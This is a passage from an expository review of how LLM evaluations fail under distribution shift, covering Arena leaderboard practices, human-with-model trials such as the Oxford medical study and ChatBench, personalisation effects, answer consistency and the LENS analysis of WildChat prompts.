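The win rate more than doubled while the exam score stayed about the same. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes and therefore can't prove anything about the live leaderboard. This is partly fair, but ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's own. The choice of MMLU for comparison is a more serious limitation. Its multiple-choice questions differ from ArenaHard's prompts in both format and topic, so the experiment can't show whether a model has learned to please Arena's visitors in particular or to chat well with anybody. Comparing against a second group of chatbot users with different interests would have been a better test.

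Companies differ in how much they can learn about Arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. The data help predict future prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena responds that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more models.

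### Ranks by kind of prompt

If models differed only in general quality, they would rank in the same order on every kind of prompt. Jung and colleagues checked this by grouping the Arena prompts into 53 categories and ranking the models by win rate within each. They compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

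The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Small categories have fewer votes, so chance will shuffle their ranks somewhat, though the researchers smoothed the win rates to limit this. But minimax-m1, which ranked 19th overall, ranked first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30, a record far too lopsided to be luck.

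A company that wants a model for cleaning up spreadsheets would choose poorly if it picked from the leaderboard's overall top five. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose and weight categories, effectively replacing the site's query distribution with the users' own.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley–Terry rating for every model on that prompt, without using categories. An ordinary leaderboard gives each model one rating for all prompts. To rank models for a set of prompts, such as last month's customer queries, one can predict the result of each match-up on each prompt and average the results. Suppose model A leads model B by 200 points on coding prompts and trails by 200 on letters. A then wins 76% of battles on coding prompts and 24% on letters. The two models tie on a site with equal numbers of both, but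 for a firm that sends 80% coding prompts and 20% letters, A should win 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 24 ≈ 66% of the time.

The method learns from Arena's votes, so it has little data on prompts unlike those Arena's visitors send. It also predicts which answer a visitor would prefer, and visitors sometimes prefer a wrong one. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check 2,143 pairs of answers to mathematical problems with a definite solution. In 23% of the pairs, exactly one answer was right, and voters who picked a winner chose the right one 74% of the time. They tended to choose wrongly on problems with taxes, discounts or complicated formulas. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, apparently because of how the answers explained the solution.

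In July 2026 Arena published a similar comparison across all subjects. Arena used search agents to check more than two million factual claims from models' answers, and found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters liked a model and how often its claims were true. Most of the top models lose points as factual accuracy gets more weight. For a buyer, this is a form of concept shift. To a visitor trying out chatbots, the better of two answers to a tax question may be the friendlier one, while to somebody filing a return it may be the correct one. Reweighting the prompts won't fix this, because the votes reflect the wrong preference for the buyer.

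### The leaderboard's current rules

Arena's policy now rules out the mismatch between tested and released models that occurred with Maverick. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Developers may still test several private variants. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after release. The new votes correct for the possibility that the developer chose a variant whose score was high by chance.

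Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes to the leaderboard. In July 2025 the site strengthened its filter against repeated prompts, which limits the number of copies of very common prompts and removes about 10% of votes. It also improved its scheme for giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. This weighting balances models but not prompts, so the ratings still depend on what visitors ask. In November 2025 the site added separate leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Each model's rank now comes with the range of ranks within its margin of error. Like the error bars on a benchmark score, this range accounts for chance in the votes but not for differences between Arena's visitors and a buyer's users.

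Changes to the site can also alter the mix of prompts. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These prompts follow earlier turns of conversation and tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the model in the earlier turns had an advantage. It now corrects for both. A model's rating can therefore move by a few points even if the model and people's opinions of it stay the same.

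### When ranks survive a shift

The case against relying on a leaderboard is weaker than these examples suggest, because models that do well on one set of questions usually do well on others. Even the least typical of Jung and colleagues' categories had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the overall order. Researchers who test many models on two related datasets often find a much tighter pattern, called accuracy on the line. If one plots each model's accuracy on the first dataset against its accuracy on the second, the points lie close to a straight line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

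Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a and b are the same for all the models. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model with 90% accuracy on the benchmark will then get 78% of users' questions right, and one with 80% will get 63%. Both benchmark scores are much too high, but they still rank the two models correctly. Whenever a is positive and the points lie exactly on the line, the models keep the same ranking even though their scores change.

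Drawing this line requires correct answers to the users' questions, which a buyer usually lacks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) develops a method that instead counts how often each pair of models gives the same answer, which requires no answer key. When accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs often lie on a line with the same a and b, a pattern called agreement on the line.

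Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84% of benchmark questions and 69% of users' questions, and another pair agrees on 70% and 51%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. Applying it to a model with a benchmark accuracy of 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 78% on users' questions, without grading any answers to them. With real data, one would use more pairs and check that they fall on a line. If they don't, the accuracies probably don't either, which is a sign that the method will not work.

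The researchers tested this in 450 fine-tuning runs of language models including GPT-2 and OPT. In one test, the questions changed from ones about Wikipedia articles to ones about Amazon reviews or Reddit posts. The estimates were off by an average of 6.3% of the true score for Amazon and 3.5% for Reddit. The method worked when each run began with a different random final layer, but the errors rose to 16.2% and 13.9% when the runs differed only in their training examples. Runs that were too similar made the same mistakes on the new questions, so they kept agreeing while their accuracy fell, and the method overestimated their accuracy. Models trained on different bodies of text also followed the line on the language tasks.

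Known exceptions to the pattern include Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different hospitals, and SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, where accuracies do not line up. The models in the language tests are also small and old by now, and the method may work less well on newer ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or a base architecture, and also if both are accurate. A buyer who used agreement between the leading models to estimate their accuracy on new questions would therefore probably overestimate it. The method also needs answers that either match or don't, so it can't be used on the letters and essays that make up much of real traffic.

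Even a tight line gives little help with the choice most buyers face. It is fitted to many models, from poor to excellent, and predicts each one's accuracy to within a few percentage points. That is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but the models on a buyer's shortlist are often closer together than that, and their order on the buyer's own questions depends on how far each lies from the line. Tuning a model to one test moves it away from the line. Singh and colleagues' three fine-tuned models differ by 26 points on ArenaHard but by only about 2 on MMLU, and the model with the lowest ArenaHard score had the highest MMLU score.

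## Benchmark questions put to models by real people

Reweighting a benchmark assumes that a model is as accurate on users' questions of a given kind as on the benchmark's. Researchers can test this by having people ask the model benchmark questions in their own words. The model may do worse because a person words the question badly or leaves something out. The person may also reach the wrong conclusion even when the model answers well, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

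### A trial with medical scenarios

The best-known study of this kind is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial from the University of Oxford. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were ill. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as one about a 20-year-old student who gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

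Three doctors agreed on the right step for each scenario, and four others listed the conditions worth considering. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one of those.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343), Command R+ (314) or a control group (301). People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 600 times per model.

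| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right step when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. In each of the three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right step. The control group chose the right step about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the answers from people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers did.

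The comparison with the models alone is a little unfair to the participants. Wrong guesses weren't penalized, so listing many conditions was an advantage, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. They also weren't ill, and for £2.25 some may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. But the control group was paid the same and had the same imaginary illnesses, so lack of effort can't easily explain why people did worse with a chatbot than without one.

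### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone and in about 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers.

Incomplete messages explain much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

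The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation. In an extreme case, two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, and it advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so the model did not have quite the same facts in both conversations, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency.

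The second loss happened after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose among the suggestions barely better than they would have at random.

An uncertainty score for one answer can't detect the second loss, because there was nothing wrong with the answer. It might detect part of the first. When a message leaves out symptoms, several illnesses fit it, and a good score should rise to reflect this data uncertainty. But the score may also stay low when the model gives the best reply to what the person typed, even if that reply is wrong for the illness the person has.

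### Exam questions as conversations

Medical scenarios are long, and the reader has to work out which details matter. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a similar comparison with 396 exam questions from MMLU. For the main study, they recruited 650 people in the US, who each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot (GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B). Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting because people with real questions usually have to type them from their heads.

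They also had each model answer every question alone, 50 times in each of several formats. In the letter-only format, which many leaderboards use, the model must reply with only A, B, C or D. In the free-text format, it can reason at length, as it would in a chat. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The letter-only figures are for prompts with five worked examples, and the "person with model" figures are for people who went straight to the chatbot.

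| Model and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Person with model | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74 | 99 | 92 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 49 | 85 | 70 | 41 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 44 | 73 | 52 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96 | 97 | 84 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 79 | 73 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 43 | 88 | 86 | 81 |
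| Llama, high school maths | 30 | 64 | 62 | 45 |
| Llama, college maths | 30 | 41 | 46 | 40 |
| Llama, physics | 57 | 62 | 67 | 46 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31 | 49 | 72 | 79 |

Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. About half of the gap therefore came from the letter-only format, which gave the models no room to work out an answer. The remaining gap varied by model. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios, while people using Llama mostly did about as well as Llama alone or better.

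As a result, GPT-4o's average lead over Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 25 points in the free-text test to 9 among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among people who first tried the question themselves. That could change a buyer's decision, since Llama is small enough to run cheaply.

The benchmark also poorly predicted which questions people using the model would get wrong. Across questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45. If involving a person had made no difference, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, even allowing for the small number of answers per question.

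To find out why, Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always got right alone. The model gave the correct answer in 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In the 36%, the failure was in the exchange, and an uncertainty score for the model's answer should have been low. Only the 21% contained a definite error for a score to flag. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first message was not a close rephrasing of the question, and for maths problems it often left out something essential. GPT-4o sorted the conversations into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

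Some people using GPT-4o also correctly answered questions that it almost always got wrong on its own. In 49% of the conversations where they succeeded, the model had given the correct answer, apparently because the person had phrased the question more helpfully. People who tried a question before consulting a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

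In nine of the ten rows of the table, people did better with a model than without one, the opposite of the Oxford trial's result. The tasks probably account for the difference. An exam question contains all the facts needed to solve it and few others, and participants could check the chatbot's reply against four options. The Oxford participants had to pick the relevant symptoms out of a page about somebody's life, then choose among conditions without a list.

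### Simulated users

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right step 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too uniform, with either all ten or none choosing the right step in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real participants.

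Training on real conversations makes simulated users more like real ones. In ChatBench, GPT-4o first simulated users with only a description of the task. The accuracy of these simulated users on each question had a correlation of 0.41 with that of real users of GPT-4o, and 0.39 with that of real users of Llama. Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned the simulator on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159, and the correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65.

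This clearly improves on the untrained simulator, but giving the model each question in free text already achieved 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. Collecting thousands of conversations and training a simulator on them therefore gained very little for Llama. The simulator also learned from people doing the same task on the same kind of question, so its results are not evidence that it would work for medical scenarios.

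### Newer models

The models in the Oxford trial are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but did not know whether users would benefit. Later studies repeat parts of the trial with other people or models, and their results vary considerably.

Some studies found large benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models averaged over 17% accuracy on biology benchmarks, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Novices with models often came close to or exceeded the level of a model working alone. The Oxford result therefore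 does not apply to every user and task. Medical students know which symptoms matter, and benchmark questions can be typed in as written.

People may get less help from a model when they must work out what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, in which models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. It suggests that novices may not recognise an incomplete answer or know what follow-up question to ask, and that benchmarks written by experts in technical language may therefore overstate how useful a model is to novices. Participants with a model became less confident that it was helpful between the second and eighth weeks.

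The closest newer evidence on medical advice to the public comes from scripted patients. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and reveal the danger later. In July 2026 they sent these to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply already gave advice on home care. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines, though the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection.

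A short instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that current models can still make the mistake.

Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health that found it directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough. These studies suggest that models still make errors of their own, but they did not involve real patients, so they can't show whether people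 have become better at using a correct answer.

### Requests that leave something out

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Ideal Instruction* that missing details also cause trouble when a model operates software for someone. Their benchmark, RUT-Bench, has 234 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare, each in seven versions. In one version the user behaves ideally. In the other six the user leaves out details, adds irrelevant ones, mentions settings that don't exist, changes goal, makes contradictory demands or gets impatient. A model succeeds only if it takes all the necessary actions in a permitted order and leaves the system in the right state.

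Five leading closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 42.9% of the tasks with ideal users. The average fell to 38.1% when users were impatient and to 23.5% when details were missing. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall success rate of the 19 models tested, at 37.3%.

That overall rate gives the seven versions equal weight, so six sevenths of the requests come from difficult users. Real users seem to be difficult much less often. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 WildChat conversations, it put 22.6% in one of the six difficult categories. GPT-5.4 completed 44.0% of tasks with ideal users and an average of 36.3% with the others. Under WildChat's mix, its success rate would therefore be 0.774 × 44.0 + 0.226 × 36.3 ≈ 42%, less than two points below its rate with ideal users. Even if every difficult user left out details, the rate would be about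 40%, and most failures would still occur with users who had explained themselves clearly.

A language model wrote all the users' messages, which may make them less erratic than real ones. It also wrote them in advance, so a model being tested may never get a useful reply if it asks for a missing detail. Yang and colleagues consider asking over-cautious because they had checked that the details could be inferred from the context. That is reasonable when a user wants to book a room and only one is free, but a model needed to ask in the case of the vomiting patient.

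### The same prompt in 800 accounts

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently for different users, because it may use what it has stored about them. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts each and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API, where the models had no information about any user, as in most benchmarks.

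Answers from people's accounts varied more than those from the programming interface on all nine prompts that asked for recommendations. Asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the programming interface and 35% of the time in people's accounts, and Patagonia 91% and 37% of the time. Different people may well want different recommendations, so this variation is not a sign of lower quality. The greater variation on the two MMLU questions is more worrying, because each has one correct answer for everybody. On one of them, the answers from people's accounts included all four options.

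Two questions are too few to show how much personal history affects accuracy in general, and Wang and colleagues deliberately picked benchmark questions on which the models' answers already varied without it. A user's history might make no difference on a question that is easy for the model. The chat apps may also use different instructions and settings from the programming interface, so some of the extra variation may be unrelated to the individual user.

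To cover more questions, the researchers ran 514 MMLU questions with simulated users, ten per simulation method. One method put a real WildChat conversation before each question, and another put a description of an invented user there. With both methods, the total score varied more than it did across repeated runs without a user. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with some simulated users than it had in any ordinary run. The variation was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard.

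Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that personalisation could completely reorder the leaderboard, because they compare one model's scores with simulated users to other models' scores without simulated users. If a user's history lowers every model's score by two points, the order stays the same. Their results do show that a difference of less than a point, such as the 0.6 between the top two models on HELM Lite, is weak evidence of which model will be more accurate for a particular user.

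On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer when old conversations were placed before the question that it had not given in ten ordinary runs. Some of those answers would have appeared in another ten ordinary runs.

### Right once and right every time

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt with no user involved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

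The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some decline is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with purely random errors, will get four tries in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Someone who asks a question once faces a 3% risk of error, but a company that runs the same check on thousands of photographs will see failures every day.

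These percentages don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so a company whose users send only text should expect a different failure rate.

With four tries and credit for any success, the top five models all reached 100%, so they could solve these problems, but not reliably. An uncertainty score is well suited to errors of this kind, because software can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. The method would be less useful for the Oxford participants, since a model can give the same answer every time to a description that leaves out the decisive symptom.

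## How user prompts change over time, between groups and between places

Anyone who fine-tunes a model on past customer messages or builds a benchmark from chat logs assumes that future messages will be similar. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this assumption on WildChat, which records the date, a scrambled IP address and a rough location for each conversation. Their framework, LENS, trains small models on one part of the log and tests them on prompts from another.

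### Dividing up WildChat

Seegmiller and Preum started with 479,000 English conversations, kept only the first message and first reply from each, and removed exact repeats. They then divided the prompts in three ways.

- **By time.** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on prompts from the earlier months answers prompts from a later one. This gives 64 pairs of training and test data.
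- **By user group.** They treated each IP address as a user and sorted users by when they first appeared (early, middle or late) and how many prompts they sent per day (low, medium or high). One of the nine combinations had too little data. The other eight give 8 × 7 = 56 pairs.
- **By place.** Nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, give 9 × 8 = 72 pairs.

In each of the 192 pairs, the model is compared head-to-head with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on prompts like the test prompts. In tests across user groups or places, the oracle trains only on data from the group or place being tested. In tests across time, it trains on data from every month up to and including the test month. The oracle never trains on the test prompts themselves.

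Both models in a pair are trained on the same number of prompts, which is 10,000 for comparisons between months or user groups and 5,000 for comparisons between places. The paper doesn't state the number for the older model in the month pairs, but it must also be 10,000 to match the paper's total of 1.56 million training prompts on each side. That total and the abstract's figure of 4.68 million both count a training set once for every pair that uses it.

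The base models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B. Each was trained separately on 27 training sets to imitate the replies that OpenAI's models had given in WildChat, which produced 81 models. The two models in a pair answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer to each or declared a tie.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of prompts

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE, Seegmiller and Preum's main measure of shift, to compare machine-written text with human text. LENS applies it to 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. The language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar prompts. An algorithm sorts all the embeddings into clusters and calculates the share of each set of prompts that falls in each cluster. This produces two histograms, P for the training prompts and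 Q for the test prompts.

A common way to compare histograms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P|Q) = Σ P(j) · ln(P(j)/Q(j)), which is 0 when they match. It becomes infinite, however, if some cluster contains training prompts but no test prompts. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and converts the results into numbers between 0 and 1:

x = e^(−c · KL(Q|R))

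y = e^(−c · KL(P|R))

Here c is a constant that sets the scale. For a given blend, x is low if users now send many prompts that were rare in training, and y is low if training included many prompts that users now rarely send. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the point (x, y) traces a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it.

Suppose there are only two clusters, stories and code, and the mix changes from 75% stories and 25% code to the reverse. At λ = ½ the blend is half stories and half code, so KL(P|R) = 0.75 · ln 1.5 + 0.25 · ln 0.5 ≈ 0.13. With c = 5, x and y are both e^(−0.65) ≈ 0.52. The score is the area under the whole curve, about 0.56. Identical mixes would score 1, and mixes with no cluster in common almost 0.

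LENS uses three other measures. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training set as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no shift and lower values mean more shift. BLEU measures how many runs of one to four words the two sets share. Perplexity measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the test prompts. The table gives averages over the three base models, with random splits of WildChat as a baseline.

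| Prompts divided by | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

All three divisions scored clearly further from 1 on MAUVE than the random baseline. Perplexity differed much less from its own baseline, and prompts from other user groups even had slightly lower perplexity than random ones. Seegmiller and Preum suspect this is because the models had already seen so much text in pre-training. If so, the prompts were unlike the fine-tuning data but still familiar to the models.

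The score of 0.05 for places probably exaggerates how different they are. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, show that MAUVE scores depend on the number of samples and clusters. They also tested MAUVE on embeddings that average over all the words of a text, as those in LENS do. Inserting stray symbols amounting to 10% of the text brought the score close to zero, and it could no longer distinguish moderate from severe damage. Kornhardt and colleagues are promoting a rival measure and tested generated text, not user prompts. Still, the ranking of the three divisions is more trustworthy than the distances between them, and a MAUVE of 0.54 is not comparable with one from a study that used other settings.

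### What "73% average loss" means

The abstract by Seegmiller and Preum mentions "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three loss rates in the table, 44%, 87% and 88%, and means that the oracle's answer won 73% of the head-to-head comparisons. But the newsletter article *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* describes it as a "73 percent average performance loss", which sounds as if the models had lost almost three quarters of their ability.

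A loss rate measures how often a model's answers lose, not how much worse they are. If one model's answers are always slightly more detailed, a judge may prefer them 88% of the time even though both models get the same facts right. The comparison also covers only two models on the same new prompts, so it doesn't show whether a model did worse on them than on prompts like those it trained on. Measuring that drop would require grading the same model on both sets.

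Ties count towards the total but not as losses. Wins, losses and ties add up to only 97% or 98%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. GPT-4o may have failed to give a usable verdict in those cases. Of the comparisons that had a winner, the models trained on older months lost 54%, where 50% would mean the age of the data made no difference. The models trained on other user groups lost 98%.

### Does the shift cause the losses?

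If a larger shift did more harm, the loss rate would rise as MAUVE falls. This happens in the month pairs, where the prompts become less alike and the older model loses more often as the gap between the training data and the test month grows. But user groups have the smallest shift of the three divisions on MAUVE, and their loss rate is about twice that of months. Their loss rate is also about the same as that of places, although MAUVE is 0.61 for user groups and 0.05 for places.

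The comparison with months is unfair because the oracles' training data are drawn differently. An oracle for a user group trains on 10,000 prompts from that group. The oracle for month 7 trains on 10,000 prompts drawn from months 0 to 7, so only about 1,250 come from month 7. If its opponent trained on months 0 to 3, half the oracle's data come from the same months as the opponent's. This makes the two models much more alike than those in the other pairs, which would keep the loss rate down even if the prompts had changed a lot.

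User groups and places make a better comparison, since the oracles in both train only on their own kind of prompt. The loss rates may be almost equal because they are near their ceiling. Models from other groups or places win only 1% or 2% of the time, so a larger shift could hardly make their results worse. Among pairs of user groups, too, MAUVE varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, but the loss rate varies by only about 4 points. With 100 prompts per pair, chance alone would produce a variation of about 3. There are exceptions among the places. Prompts from Tokyo and California are unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with the average of 88%. On the whole, however, the size of the measured shift is a poor predictor of how often a model will lose.

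The loss rates for groups and places are high enough to need a separate explanation. Winning 98% of decided battles corresponds to a lead of about 670 points on Arena's rating scale, which is a very large gap between two copies of one base model that differ only in which 10,000 conversations they trained on. Better training data in some groups can't explain the gap, because every group's model is tested both on its own group's prompts and on other groups' prompts, and the model trained on the group that supplied the prompts nearly always wins.

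Repetition in WildChat may explain part of it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in 81,196 conversations, and removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), a similar clean-up reduced about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. Seegmiller and Preum removed only exact repeats, and when they read a sample of prompts, they came across variations of one template from a high-volume user several times. The training and test prompts for a group come from the same users, so an oracle may have trained on a test prompt with one word changed, along with a good answer to it.

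A few prolific people can also make a place look distinctive. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that 34% of English WildChat conversations ask for fiction, but only 7.1% do when one conversation is counted per user. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% produced over 80% of the fiction. Both of the Pennsylvanian prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print ask for a script about college sports, which may reflect one fan's interests more than the state's. The differences LENS reports between places may largely be differences between their heaviest users.

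Two more tests would help settle this. One would keep all of each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data, as *Flipping the Dialogue* does. The other would train two models on separate random samples and check that each wins about half the time. Seegmiller and Preum use random samples as a baseline for the shift measures but don't report loss rates for those samples.

Another problem with the month pairs is that the training answers changed along with the prompts. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) note in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that WildChat offered GPT-3.5 from the start but GPT-4 fully only from October 2023. An oracle trained on later months could therefore learn from GPT-4's answers, while a model trained only on early months mostly could not. The oracle might perform better for that reason even if users had never changed what they asked.

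### Which models the results apply to

The base models had learned to continue text but not to act as assistants, so nearly all their skill at following instructions came from 5,000 or 10,000 examples. A commercial chatbot trains on far more varied requests, and its performance probably drops less when its users change. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better against its oracles than the 7-billion one, but such a narrow range of sizes is weak evidence of how a leading model would behave. The results are more relevant to small specialised models for uses such as customer service, which are Seegmiller and Preum's main concern.

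Restricting the data to English removes an obvious difference between places, though the filter is imperfect, since one of the Paris prompts is in French. Using only first messages leaves out the follow-up questions that make up much of a long conversation. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the users were not asked which they would have preferred. Its instructions were to consider helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, among other things, so a preference for the oracle's answer doesn't show that the other answer was wrong. GPT-4o may also favour the style of OpenAI's earlier models, which the oracle had learned to imitate on this kind of prompt.

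### Why prompts change

There are two ways in which a population's prompts can change: the same people may start to write differently, or different people may arrive. Zhu and colleagues studied the first with 139,535 conversations from 7,955 WildChat users. They separated what each opening prompt asked for from the wording around it, such as "can you help me" or "please". They then counted how many distinct kinds of request and of wording each regular user had produced by their i-th conversation, and fitted a formula to each:

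kinds of request ≈ 0.645 · i + 0.898

kinds of wording ≈ 1.004 · ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

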